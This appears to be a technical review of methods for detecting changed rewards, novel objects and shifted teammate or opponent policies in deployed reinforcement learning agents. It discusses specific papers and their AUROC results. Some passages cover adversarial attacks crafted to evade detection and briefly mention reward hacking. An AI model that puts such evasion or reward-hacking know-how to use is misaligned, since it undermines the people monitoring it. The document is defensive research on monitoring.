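After 10,000 normal steps, each step had a 0.5 probability of using an extra 2% of the battery. This raised average use per step from about 1.1% to about 2.1%, and the anomaly score became high. Zhang and colleagues call this a reward anomaly and attribute it to a malfunctioning engine. But the rule that reward equals battery use did not change. If the battery level counts as part of the drone's state, this is a dynamics shift, more like the blocked aisle than the manager's new penalty.

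Another experiment simulated a faulty navigation system that sent the drone clockwise 90% of the time. The drone then tends to reach L3 by the longer route, having used 6%. The same score rises, so it can't be used to distinguish a bad engine from bad navigation.

A further test used Reacher, the simulated arm, and subtracted 1, 5 or 10 from the reward with probability 0.5 at each step. These changes are huge, because the starting policy earned about −4 over a whole episode and even the smallest deduction subtracts 4 every eight steps on average. The detector reported anomaly probabilities above 0.8, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how variable the rewards were, and warn that false alarms become more likely. They say simple heuristics would do better on these tasks, and present the method as a proof of concept.

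### Weighting the rewards within an episode

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied a frozen agent whose rewards start to fall, which is the case closest to deployment. Standard tests such as CUSUM usually assume that samples are independent and identically distributed, but rewards within an episode are neither. A running robot that stumbles will probably be slow for a while, so one low reward makes the next more likely. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the correlations lasted for hundreds of steps, and the variance of the rewards changed over the 1,000-step episode.

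Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat the rewards of a whole episode as one vector X, and estimate its mean and covariance matrix Σ from earlier episodes. Suppose the change lowers every reward by the same amount and the rewards are normally distributed. Then the best possible test raises an alarm when

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

falls below a threshold, where 1 is a vector of ones. In effect, each reward gets a weight that depends on how noisy it is and on how its noise relates to that of the others.

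Suppose an episode has two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.9, and a change lowers both by 1. The plain mean falls by only 0.51 of its own standard deviation, while the first reward alone falls by 1.00, so including the noisy second reward in a plain average makes detection worse. The formula gives weights of 3.7 and −1.0, and the weighted sum falls by 1.64 standard deviations. The second weight is negative because the two rewards share most of their noise, and subtracting about a quarter of the second reward from the first cancels much of it.

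Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference data, stringing them together into simulated runs, and choosing the value at which 5% of these runs contain a false alarm. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each episode. On fresh normal data, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5% per run of 30 or 50 episodes.

The experiments tested frozen agents on HalfCheetah, on a pendulum that the agent has to keep upright, and on a simulated walking person. Some changes raised the control cost, the part of the reward that penalizes the agent for the force it applies, and so changed the reward rule itself. Others altered the physics, such as gravity, mass or the length of the pendulum.

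The covariance-based tests detected the raised control cost in every run in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean missed every increase on the pendulum, even when the cost was three times the original. On HalfCheetah, detecting a 30% increase took about the last five episodes, but a 10% increase required the last 50. For some changes on HalfCheetah, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten full episodes, just as the first reward alone works better than the plain mean in the example.

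The weighting fails when rewards don't all fall together. In the two-reward example, a fall in the second reward alone raises s, because its weight is negative, so the deterioration registers as an improvement. Similarly, when the experimenters lengthened the pendulum, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. Combining the weighted test with the plain mean and a general test for shifts in any direction gave at least reasonable results in every scenario.

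An alarm from these tests does not identify the cause, since higher control costs and stronger gravity both trigger one. On a shortened pendulum, the tests could raise an alarm even though the average reward rose, because the heavily weighted rewards fell. The tests also detect only deterioration, so they might miss a reward sensor stuck at a high value, although Greenberg and Mannor say that the method extends easily to changes in either direction.

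### A changed rule in a gridworld

Ray (2026), in *Beyond a Single Signal*, tested a changed reward rule on its own. The detector, SPECTRE-G2, computes eight anomaly scores from neural networks, ranks them on artificial anomalies, and uses the best one or the average of the best two. One of its four test beds is a 10 by 10 grid with an agent and an object of type A or B. The state is the agent's position, the object's position and their proximity, which is 1/(1 + distance). In training, the reward is 1.5 times the proximity for A and −1 times the proximity for B. After the change, A pays 2.0 if the proximity exceeds 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise, and B pays −2.0 or −0.1. (Another test set adds a new type of object.)

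SPECTRE-G2 reached an AUROC of 0.846 and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.843, a gap smaller than the variation between random seeds. The best of the other eleven baselines reached 0.690. At a threshold that catches 95% of the changed steps, SPECTRE-G2 raised false alarms on 82% of the normal ones.

Ray does not say whether the detector takes the reward as input, and the listed state variables do not include it. If the detector uses only those variables and the agent moves the same way before and after the change, the AUROC should be 0.5. The score of 0.846 therefore suggests that either the reward reached the detector in some form or the two test sets differ in another way. The result is weak evidence that a detector can identify a new rule without using rewards.

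If the detector did read the reward, 0.846 is low. On this grid, the proximity exceeds 0.5 only when the agent stands on the object. Everywhere else, A now gives 0.1, whereas the old formula never gave less than 0.109, even from the opposite corner. B's new −0.1 matches the old formula only at a distance of 9 cells. A program that compared each reward with the old formula would therefore raise no false alarms and catch nearly every changed step. This check is easy here because the old rule is simple and has no noise.

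### Separate monitors for rewards and transitions

Little work published in 2025 and 2026 studies reward changes in a frozen, deployed agent. Most of the closest studies involve agents that are still learning. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* covers how to detect drifts, including reward changes, from sequences of states and actions. A reward change would not alter those sequences if the policy were frozen, so the method can detect one only if the agent adapts to the new rewards.

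*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) separates rule changes from dynamics shifts most clearly. For every combination of state, action and step number, the method keeps a history of rewards and a history for each possible next state, which records a 1 each time the agent went there and a 0 each time it did not. A statistical test checks each history for a shift in its mean. A shift in a reward history points to a change in the reward rule or signal, and a shift in a next-state history points to a change in the dynamics.

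For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, DARLING needs 8,000 reward histories and 800,000 transition histories. To fill them, it regularly runs an episode in which the agent acts at random, which would not be allowed in a warehouse with people in it. It also ignores which history raised the alarm and restarts the learning in every case. Still, direct tests have an advantage over watching overall performance. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER, an earlier method that raises an alarm when performance falls short of a theoretical guarantee, would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its alarm could go off.

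Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, monitored observation and reward prediction errors on a real one-tenth-scale model car. A learned model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards, and an alarm goes off when either prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its running average. The car's reward grows with its speed and falls when it hits a wall. When they moved the policy from simulation to the real car, the observation error rose sharply at once and the reward fell soon after.

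Putting socks on the car's rear wheels then lowered the reward by about 20%, as the car slipped and spun in corners, but barely changed the average observation error. The error in predicting the car's rotation jumped, but averaging it with the errors for the other readings hid this. A lower reward with a normal average observation error therefore doesn't always mean that the reward rule has changed.

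The reward error in this design doesn't isolate a change in the rule either. The model predicts rewards along an imagined future, so its error can grow whenever the car ends up somewhere unexpected, even if the rule is the same. To test the rule, a monitor has to predict the reward for the step that actually happened. Domberg and Schildbach introduced only physical faults, so their experiments don't show how the method would respond to a new rule.

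Agents can also earn high rewards by exploiting flaws in a reward rule that has not changed, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built detectors for six types, including tampering with the reward itself, and analysed 15,247 training episodes. Because the study covered only training, it doesn't show how often a reward signal goes wrong in operation.

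### When no reward arrives after deployment

All of these monitors need rewards, which may not be available after deployment. Rewards are easiest to obtain when they come from what the machine already measures, such as the model car's speed and collisions or the drone's battery.

Rewards that an agent computes for itself can't reveal a change in the reward rule. If the warehouse vehicle applies last month's formula to its own log, the result depends only on its observations and actions. When the manager gives chilled goods priority, the same log still produces the same rewards. This kind of monitor can reveal a blocked aisle or a slippery floor, but evidence of a new rule has to come from outside the vehicle.

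Task success is the easiest substitute to measure, but it may be too coarse. The vehicle that delivers the wrong order first still delivers all its orders, so its success rate stays the same. A supervisor's ratings would reflect the new priority, but people can rate only a fraction of the trips. Suppose the supervisor rates one trip in 20 and approves 95% of those before the change and 80% after it. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM test that allows one false alarm per 1,000 ratings needs about 25 ratings, or roughly 500 trips, to detect the change. The same alarm would go off if the supervisor became stricter, which is the corrupted-signal problem again.

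Delayed outcomes, such as complaints about spoiled food, may be the closest measure of what the manager cares about, but a detector that relies on them can't flag a problem until a complaint arrives. Noise adds to the delay. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva identify noise as the main limitation of reward-based monitoring, even when rewards are available at every step.

Greenberg and Mannor's test works on rewards or any other signal that repeats from episode to episode, such as the time a vehicle takes for each leg of a standard trip. It needs a record of normal episodes to estimate the correlations, and 300 were enough for reasonable results on HalfCheetah.

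## Experiments with unfamiliar objects

A change in the reward rule doesn't change anything the agent observes. A new object may be obvious as soon as it comes into view, or it may be mistaken for a familiar one until the agent runs into it, depending on what the agent's record contains.

### First sight and first contact

When the warehouse vehicle records only the positions and weights of pallets, the first sign that a pallet has wheels is that it rolls after a nudge, which can take many trips. Suppose the vehicle nudges a pallet on one trip in 20, one pallet in ten has wheels, and a wheeled pallet rolls at 41% of nudges. A wheeled pallet then first rolls after about 1/(0.05 × 0.1 × 0.41) ≈ 490 trips on average. Ordinary pallets, which roll at 5% of nudges, will also have rolled about once by then, so if a detector raised an alarm at every roll, about half its alarms would be false.

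The hardest case is an object that looks familiar but behaves differently. Pinto, Xue and colleagues studied it in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021), using a clone of Angry Birds, a video game where the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering behind wood, ice and stone. In the normal game, objects that look alike have the same mass, friction and bounciness. A novel object looks like a normal one but differs in these properties, such as a pig that bounces higher than the other pigs.

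A player can notice the bouncy pig only by finding a shot that moves it in a way that depends on the changed property. A block with altered friction, for example, moves normally if it only falls through the air. If no such shot is available, even a perfect player can't detect the change. Pinto and colleagues used the layout of each level to calculate how hard detection should be for a player who notices every departure from normal movement. The calculated difficulty agreed with how hard human players found it.

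### A door that needs a different key

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that changes the rules of MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, at whatever episode the experimenter chooses. It comes with eleven ready-made changes to doors, keys, lava and the agent's actions. In one, a yellow key opens a locked door throughout training, and afterwards only a blue key does. Both keys were on the grid from the beginning, so nothing looks new.

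In their test of this change, the agent trained for 500,000 steps before the keys switched. Its average reward then fell to about 0.05 out of a possible 1 and took about 300,000 more steps to return to 0.8. The agent had no detector and kept learning after the switch, so these figures measure harm and recovery rather than detection.

Balloch later added a detector, WorldCloner, in a doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024). WorldCloner learns rules from normal play, each with a condition, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent stands at the locked door with the yellow key and chooses "unlock", the door unlocks. Once the policy has settled, it and the rules both stop changing. WorldCloner raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row, among other triggers.

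When the keys change, the second failed attempt at the door sets off the alarm. The rules use each object's type, colour and position, the agent's inventory, and whether the door is locked. None of these variables specifies which key fits, so a state detector would have missed the change. Two failures are convincing here because the grid has no randomness. If the lock stuck on one attempt in ten, a working key would fail twice in a row on 1% of visits.

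Balloch also made deadly lava safe to walk on, which opened a shorter route to the goal. The lava looked the same, and the agents had learned to avoid it. WorldCloner and a standard learning agent took more than 25,000 steps to react. DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned model of the world, never found the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its policy never tried the lava and no new data corrected the model. When Balloch made the opposite change and turned safe lava deadly, the agents reacted much sooner, presumably because their usual route crossed it.

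### Surprise in a learned world model

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) turned DreamerV2's world model into a detector and tested it with frozen policies that take images as input. At each step, the model summarizes the situation from its memory of the episode and the current image. It also predicts that summary from memory alone. Surprise is the gap between the two, which is normally small.

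Engineers usually have to choose how much surprise should set off an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this by asking the model for two more predictions, one from the image alone and one from neither memory nor image. The detector raises an alarm when

KL(full ‖ memory) > KL(full ‖ neither) − KL(full ‖ image)

Here "full" is the summary from both sources, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

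As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that on a normal step the full summary is 1 unit from the memory prediction, 4 from the image prediction and 10 from the prediction based on neither. The left side is 1 and the right side is 10 − 4 = 6, so there is no alarm. Then lava appears where the model predicted bare floor, and the left side rises to 7. The image prediction also gets worse because the image is unfamiliar. It is now 8 units off, so the right side falls to 10 − 8 = 2. Since 7 is greater than 2, the alarm goes off.

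The rule is an approximation because KL divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance, and Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can hold when nothing is new. In their tests, though, the false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every normal environment. At a 1% rate, a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second could still raise a false alarm every ten seconds.

Detection delay was measured from when the agent could first have noticed the change. For lava, this was when it entered the agent's view, and for a door that no longer opened, it was the agent's first attempt to open it. Otherwise the delay would mostly have reflected how long the agent took to walk to the lava or door.

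By this measure, the detector flagged new lava an average of 0.11 steps after first sight, and a missing door after 0.12. It reacted just as quickly to changes that left the rules alone. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the experimenters turned every car black but left the cars' movement unchanged. The detector raised an alarm at essentially the first frame with black cars, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. This alarm could be useful, because a policy trained on coloured cars may cope badly with black ones, but the detector would also raise it if the policy coped well.

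RIQN, the recurrent predictor from Danesh and Fern's tests, flagged the lava even sooner, but this is weak evidence that it detected the lava. Its false alarm rate was 52% in the same environment without lava, so it would often have raised an alarm at that moment anyway.

The detector's AUROC on lava was only 0.73, although its detection delay was short. A single surprising step is enough to trigger an alarm, but the AUROC covers all the steps after the lava appears. The surprise may fade once the lava is in the model's memory, because the model then predicts that the lava will stay.

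A detector can respond to an unfamiliar view instead of a changed object. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their detector with a goal square that looked the same but no longer ended the episode when the agent reached it. They counted a detection as correct only if the agent was interacting with this false goal, and accuracy was 49%. Many alarms went off at the doorway instead. The agent had always trained from left to right, so it had never needed to look back at the door from the far side. When they trained it from both sides, accuracy rose to 91%.

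The policy's own uncertainty was weakly related to the model's surprise at every stage of training, so an engineer who monitored only the policy might have missed these changes.

### New objects that change only the picture

Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) collected the images in *NovelCraft* from an agent that gathers materials and builds a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft. They inserted 51 types of object, such as jukeboxes and explosives, that neither helped nor hindered the agent. They also made two changes that did affect the task, adding fences that blocked access to trees and a tree with distinctive bark that yielded more wood. The agent worked from a list of objects and positions and never used the images, so an object's strange appearance could not affect its decisions.

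In the test set, 20,988 images came from episodes with a new object, but the object covered at least 1% of the picture in only 3,530 of them (17%). Over whole episodes, a detector that was perfect on those images and at chance on the rest would have an AUROC of only 0.585. Feeney and colleagues therefore filtered out the other images for their visual tests. A deployed agent can't filter its images this way and has to wait until the object comes into view.

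The list of objects includes those outside the agent's view, which a camera image can't show. A program that compared the names on the list with those in the training data could flag a jukebox on the first step, before the agent had turned to face it. Combining the list with the images improved detection and shortened the time it took. For images alone, Feeney and colleagues found that the methods with the best AUROC could do worse than simpler ones when avoiding false alarms mattered most.

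Of the 44 types of change reserved for testing, 43 were harmless objects. A detector can therefore do very well on NovelCraft without being able to notice that an object behaves strangely.

Ray's SPECTRE-G2, which combines several anomaly scores, had an AUROC of 0.982 at detecting a new object in a grid world. The agent moved at random among objects of type A or B, and then a third type, C, appeared. C gave a reward of 2.0 when the agent was at a medium distance and −0.5 otherwise. At a threshold that caught 95% of the steps with the new object, the false-alarm rate was 4.5%. The Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.980. Nine of the twelve baselines scored between 0.45 and 0.57, and all nine used a network's confidence or uncertainty. This fits the earlier point that a network can be confident about an unfamiliar input.

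It is less clear what was new in the data. The state variables that Ray lists do not include the object's type, so if the detector had only these, C would look just like A or B. The high score suggests that the input also included a code for the type, or the reward. A third type code would never have occurred in training, and neither would a reward of 2.0, since A never gave more than 1.5. In either case, the detector only had to recognize a number outside the usual range. C moved and reacted to the agent as A and B did, so the test does not show whether the detector would notice a pallet that rolls.

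### Secret changes to Monopoly

In most of these experiments, the researchers who built the detector also chose the changes, or at least knew what they were. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) separated the two jobs in its SAIL-ON program. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the program aimed to create AI systems that act appropriately when something violates their assumptions about the world.

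Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, entered an agent in the program's Monopoly evaluation. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators introduced one change in one of the games and kept it for the remaining games. The agent was a hand-built planner, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the evaluation is useful because an independent team kept the changes secret.

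The agent stored the expected values of rents, prices and other features of the game and compared them with what it observed. It could read some values directly from the state of the board. It could learn others only after an action, such as selling a property, and it had to estimate the odds of the dice from repeated rolls.

A trial counted as a success only if the agent detected the change and had raised no false alarm before it.

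| Type of change | Example | Successful trials (easy, medium, hard) | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | a new kind of property or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 20%, 20%, 24% |
| Changed attribute | a different rent or mortgage rate | 90%, 90%, 75% | 80%, 90%, 20% |
| Changed representation | properties in new positions or colour sets | 52%, 32%, 32% | 3%, 13%, 20% |

The scoring penalizes false alarms heavily. If the change arrives in game 50, a detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of normal games would score only 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 61%, even if it never missed a change. But the low scores for new classes probably come from missed changes rather than false alarms. The same agent succeeded in 90% of the easier trials with changed attributes, so it can't have raised many false alarms before the change, unless the changes in those trials came much earlier.

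This is the reverse of Ray's result, where the new type of object was easy to detect. The Monopoly agent checked a list of attributes. A different rent is a new value for an attribute on that list, but a new class of property may have features that are not on the list.

Better detection also did not always mean better play. With hard changes to the representation, the agent succeeded in only 32% of the detection trials but won 82% of its games, more than the 76% it won before any change. With hard new classes, it succeeded in 48% of the trials but won only 29% of its games.

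### Whether new looks predict new behaviour

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the same detectors on changes in appearance and changes in behaviour within the same games, so the results for the two kinds of change can be compared directly. Their second detector, PP-Mare, does a pixel-by-pixel comparison of two images that the world model generates, one before it receives the real image and one after. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

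| Game | Change | First evidence | World-model surprise | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and key | lava appears | on sight | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Door and key | door no longer opens | on contact | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Boxing | the two boxers look identical | on sight | at least 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Boxing | one of the agent's arms stops working | on use | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
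| Freeway | cars turn black | on sight | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Freeway | cars stop moving | on sight | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

A detector that does well on new looks may not do well on new behaviour. In the door-and-key game, PP-Mare was slightly ahead of the surprise detector on the lava, which tested new looks, but clearly last on the broken door, which tested new behaviour. The surprise detector came first on the door. A world model trained on thousands of examples of a key opening a door strongly predicts that the door will open, so a door that stays shut contradicts that prediction.

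In Boxing, the surprise detector did best on both changes. It had a near-perfect score and almost no delay on the identical boxers, but on the disabled arm its AUROC was 0.71 and its alarm came about 53 steps after the agent first tried to use the arm. A missing punch may be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation of a fight.

The two changes in Freeway were about equally easy to detect, probably because the cars' behaviour is visible from a distance. A car that stands still looks wrong within a frame or two, without the agent having to touch it. The result still depended on the world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues replaced DreamerV2 with a world model built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the AUROC was 0.88 for black cars and 0.68 for stationary ones, and the delay rose from 2.8 steps to 13.4.

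Ray's experiment supports the same conclusion. SPECTRE-G2's false-alarm rate was 4.5% for the new object, but 82% when the familiar objects A and B began to give different rewards. So a high score on unfamiliar objects is weak evidence that a detector will notice a change in a familiar object, particularly when the change shows only on contact.

These comparisons do not control for the size of the change. A disabled arm may be a smaller change than an opponent who looks exactly like the agent. A better test would vary the appearance and behaviour of one object separately. In a grid world, for example, the test could paint a safe floor tile red, make an ordinary-looking tile deadly, and then do both to the same tile.

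## Experiments with other agents that change their behavior

A teammate that starts to follow a different policy usually looks the same as before and changes only in its actions, whereas lava or a strange pallet may look new. To test directly for a change in policy, a detector needs a record of the teammate's actions and a model of what it normally does in each situation.

A detector that models only the next state can't distinguish a change in another agent's policy from a change in the environment's physics. A detector that models each of the other agents' actions can, and it also identifies which agent changed.

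### Teammates that score one another

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had the members of a team monitor each other. They trained the team and froze its policies. Then, for each pair of agents, they trained a recurrent network to predict the second agent's next action from the first agent's own observations. If the network gives an action b the probability p(b), the score for that step is

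log( p(b) / max p )

where max p is the probability of the likeliest action. The score is 0 when the teammate does the likeliest thing and negative otherwise. The detector averages the scores and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

For example, a forklift driver who yields with probability 0.9 scores 0 for yielding and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 for refusing, and so averages −0.22. With the same scores for each action, a new driver who yields with probability 0.3 averages −1.54.

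An adversary interfered with one agent, the victim, in each team. Two of the tasks were battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten. In the third, three hunters chased a prey, and in the fourth, five agents gathered food on a small grid. When the adversary chose the victim's actions, the AUROC was 1.00 in both battles and 0.98 in the other two tasks. When it corrupted the victim's observations, the AUROC was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in the chase and 0.873 in the food task. The teammates never saw the corrupted observations and detected the fault through the victim's actions. The same event is therefore observation corruption for the victim and a change in another agent's behavior for its teammates.

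These AUROCs are for whole episodes, and an attacked episode counts as detected if any teammate raises an alarm at any step, so they are not comparable with the per-step AUROCs from tests of sensors and dynamics. In the ten-unit battle, where episodes lasted up to 150 steps, the average detection delay was under 10 steps at a false-alarm rate close to zero.

### Joint forces and a two-sided test

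Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as the forces that a robot applies to its joints. The network now predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the score of an action a is

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

If the prediction is right, z averages −d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of action dimensions. For a simulated walking robot with four joint forces, z should therefore average −2, and the measured average was −2.01. The normal average stays constant as the robot's situation changes, so a CUSUM test can add up departures from it.

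The test checks for both unusually high and unusually low scores, unlike the 2023 version. A forklift driver who yields at every crossing has an average score of 0, above the normal −0.22. A detector that reacts only to low scores would miss this change in the driver's policy.

The table gives the AUROC for four attacks in four simulated tasks. The figure in brackets is the reward the team lost under that attack, as a share of what it lost under the most damaging attack.

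| Attack on one agent | Robots carry a package | Hunters chase a prey | Hunters chase a food gatherer | Pistons move a ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging actions | 0.996 (100%) | 0.993 (100%) | 0.995 (100%) | 0.999 (100%) |
| Damaging actions chosen to avoid detection | 0.929 (89%) | 0.988 (99%) | 0.992 (90%) | 0.907 (91%) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (66%) | 0.843 (91%) | 0.677 (66%) | 0.997 (18%) |
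| Small changes to normal actions | 0.674 (32%) | 0.653 (31%) | 0.884 (27%) | 0.581 (9%) |

The table only partly supports Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. Random actions in the third task lowered the team's performance two-thirds as much as the worst attack did, and the AUROC was 0.677. Small changes to the package carriers' actions lowered it a third as much, with an AUROC of 0.674.

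The results also depend on tuning. The researchers chose a different CUSUM allowance for almost every task, and doubling it for the package carriers lowered the AUROC on random actions from 0.99 to 0.55. An engineer who doesn't know what the change will look like can't be sure of choosing the right value.

Kazari and colleagues compared a detector that models actions with the Mahalanobis detector that Zhang, Sun and colleagues had tested on Atari games. They adapted the Mahalanobis detector so that each agent scored only its own observations while a teammate was under attack. On the most damaging attack, its AUROC was 0.61 for the package carriers and 0.55 for the hunters in the first chase, against 0.996 and 0.993 for the detector that modelled actions. The Mahalanobis detector requires discrete actions, so the researchers divided each action into three coarse levels, which may have reduced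 its accuracy. They did not test a transition detector, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gap a next-state model would close.

### Taxis, ships and outside observers

Kazari and colleagues' detectors learn the policy of one particular teammate. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes an outside observer who has only recordings of many normal agents, without rewards or a model of the environment. Its detector trains a neural network to imitate the recorded decisions, then extracts two features from it. The first is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, by the network's estimate. The second is whether the estimated value of the agent's situation rises over time, as it should when an agent approaches its goal. For example, a taxi on a detour might make a reasonable turn at every junction and still get no closer to its destination.

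The recordings came from taxis in Chengdu, China, cargo ships and tankers near Australia, and a simulated lunar lander. Wang and colleagues made the anomalies themselves. To simulate a changed policy, they replaced 60% of a taxi's or ship's route with a detour, or let a much worse pilot fly the lander. To simulate a random disturbance, they added random turns to the taxis' routes and noise to the other recordings. The table gives F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. A perfect detector scores 100.

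| Recordings | Changed policy: OIL-AD | Changed policy: best rival | Random disturbance: OIL-AD | Random disturbance: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 99.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Taxis | 80.4 | 65.2 | 80.4 | 45.6 |
| Ships | 39.6 | 31.3 | 45.5 | 23.7 |

The scores fall as normal behaviour becomes more varied. The lander has one goal and one pilot, while the ships have many destinations and no roads to keep them on similar paths. For ships on a detour, only 29% of OIL-AD's alarms were correct, even though 9.1% of the test trajectories were anomalous. That implies false alarms on about 16% of normal voyages. If only 1% of voyages were anomalous, about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

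Real performance could be even worse, because Wang and colleagues tuned every method for its best F1 score, which requires labelled anomalies. The detector also raises alarms for a bad pilot and noise in the recorded readings, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean the agent's policy changed.

### Opponents that switch between policies

Research on opponents that switch policy is older and usually aims to choose a better response. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe MDP-CL, which learns a model of the opponent, keeps learning a second one, and signals a switch when the two differ by more than a threshold. MDP-CL and a related method, DriftER, both assume that the opponent keeps the same policy long enough for the agent to learn it.

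*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this learning period by giving the agent a bank of policies that the other agent might follow. The detector keeps a running error total for each policy. When the other agent acts, the detector adds 1 − p to the total, where p is the probability of that action under the policy. It then subtracts an allowance that lies between the error expected if the policy is right and the error expected from random actions. The total stays between zero and a threshold. When the total for the currently assumed policy reaches the threshold, the detector reports a switch and adopts the policy with the lowest total.

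This is close to a CUSUM test. If the bank contains the forklift driver who yields with probability 0.9, the expected error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The error from random actions is 0.5. With 90% of the weight on 0.18 and 10% on 0.5, the allowance is 0.212, so the total tends to fall by 0.032 per crossing with the old driver. With the new driver, who yields with probability 0.3, the average error is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. The total then climbs by about 0.45 per crossing and reaches a threshold of 4 after about nine crossings.

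In the test, two agents had to catch two prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and one of them switched its target every 100 steps. The other agent earned a mean reward of 90.0 with the detector, while an agent that had trained with a switching partner but had no model of it earned 60.1. This result reflects both the quality of the detector and the value of having a prepared response to each policy. The bank also contained both policies that the switching agent used. Against a third policy, the detector could only choose the closest known one. Mridul and colleagues leave unforeseen policies to future work.

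Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a test with a much stronger guarantee against false alarms. It works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the agent has departed from its expected policy. Each observed action multiplies the stake by

(probability under the suspected policy) / (probability under the expected policy)

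For the two forklift drivers, yielding multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and refusing multiplies it by 0.7/0.1 = 7. If the driver still follows the old policy, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. A 5% false-alarm rate per step doesn't provide a similar limit over the whole test.

With the new driver, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 1.03 per crossing, so it reaches ln 100 = 4.6 after about five crossings. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detection takes about 104 crossings if the probability of yielding drops only to 0.8, and about 376 if it drops to 0.85, assuming the test bets on the right alternative in each case. Halving the change nearly quadruples the delay. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated football game and in a chase game where the monitor did not know the size of the change and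 spread its bets over several sizes.

The test has two practical limitations. First, the monitor must be given the expected policy, whereas Kazari and colleagues' detectors learn it from data. Second, the stake shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 100 crossings with the old driver, its logarithm would be about −79, and it would then take about 81 crossings with a new driver to reach the alarm level. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but it has no lifetime limit on false alarms.

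### When every move is legal

An opponent can be anomalous without breaking any rule. Kazari and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Adam Gleave and colleagues, who showed that an opponent can make a trained agent fail in a competitive game through its actions alone. Even strong game-playing agents can fail this way. A program that checks for illegal moves would miss such an opponent, and a detector that scores one state at a time may miss it too.

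A detector that checks one state at a time can miss a change in an opponent's behavior. In a game from *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026), players take turns picking up one or two stones from a pile, and whoever picks up the last stone wins. Perfect play is to leave a multiple of three. Suppose the opponent took one or two stones at random during training, but after deployment it leaves a multiple of three whenever it can. The agent starts to lose, but every pile size it meets also appeared in training. Piles of three and six have only become more common, which a detector can't establish from any single pile.

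Modelling the opponent's actions is not always enough either. In this game, both moves had a probability of 0.5 in training, so Kazari and colleagues' 2023 score is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for every move, before and after the change. They had the same problem in their chase task, where the agents' first few actions are almost random and the scores stay near zero whether or not there is an attack. The betting test can detect the change because each move that leaves a multiple of three is twice as likely under the new policy. Seven such moves raise a stake of 1 to 2⁷ = 128. If the monitor had placed only a tenth of that stake on this alternative, it would need ten such moves to pass 100.

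*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) uses a simulation to compare the two kinds of monitor on AI systems in finance. The agents chose among eight types of action, one of them prohibited. Their behaviour first shifted among the seven permitted types and only later towards the prohibited one. A monitor that compared the mix of actions with the expected mix raised alarms during the first phase, when there were no prohibited actions for the other monitor to count. The simulation was designed to drift in that order, so it shows that an early warning is possible, but not that real systems drift this way.

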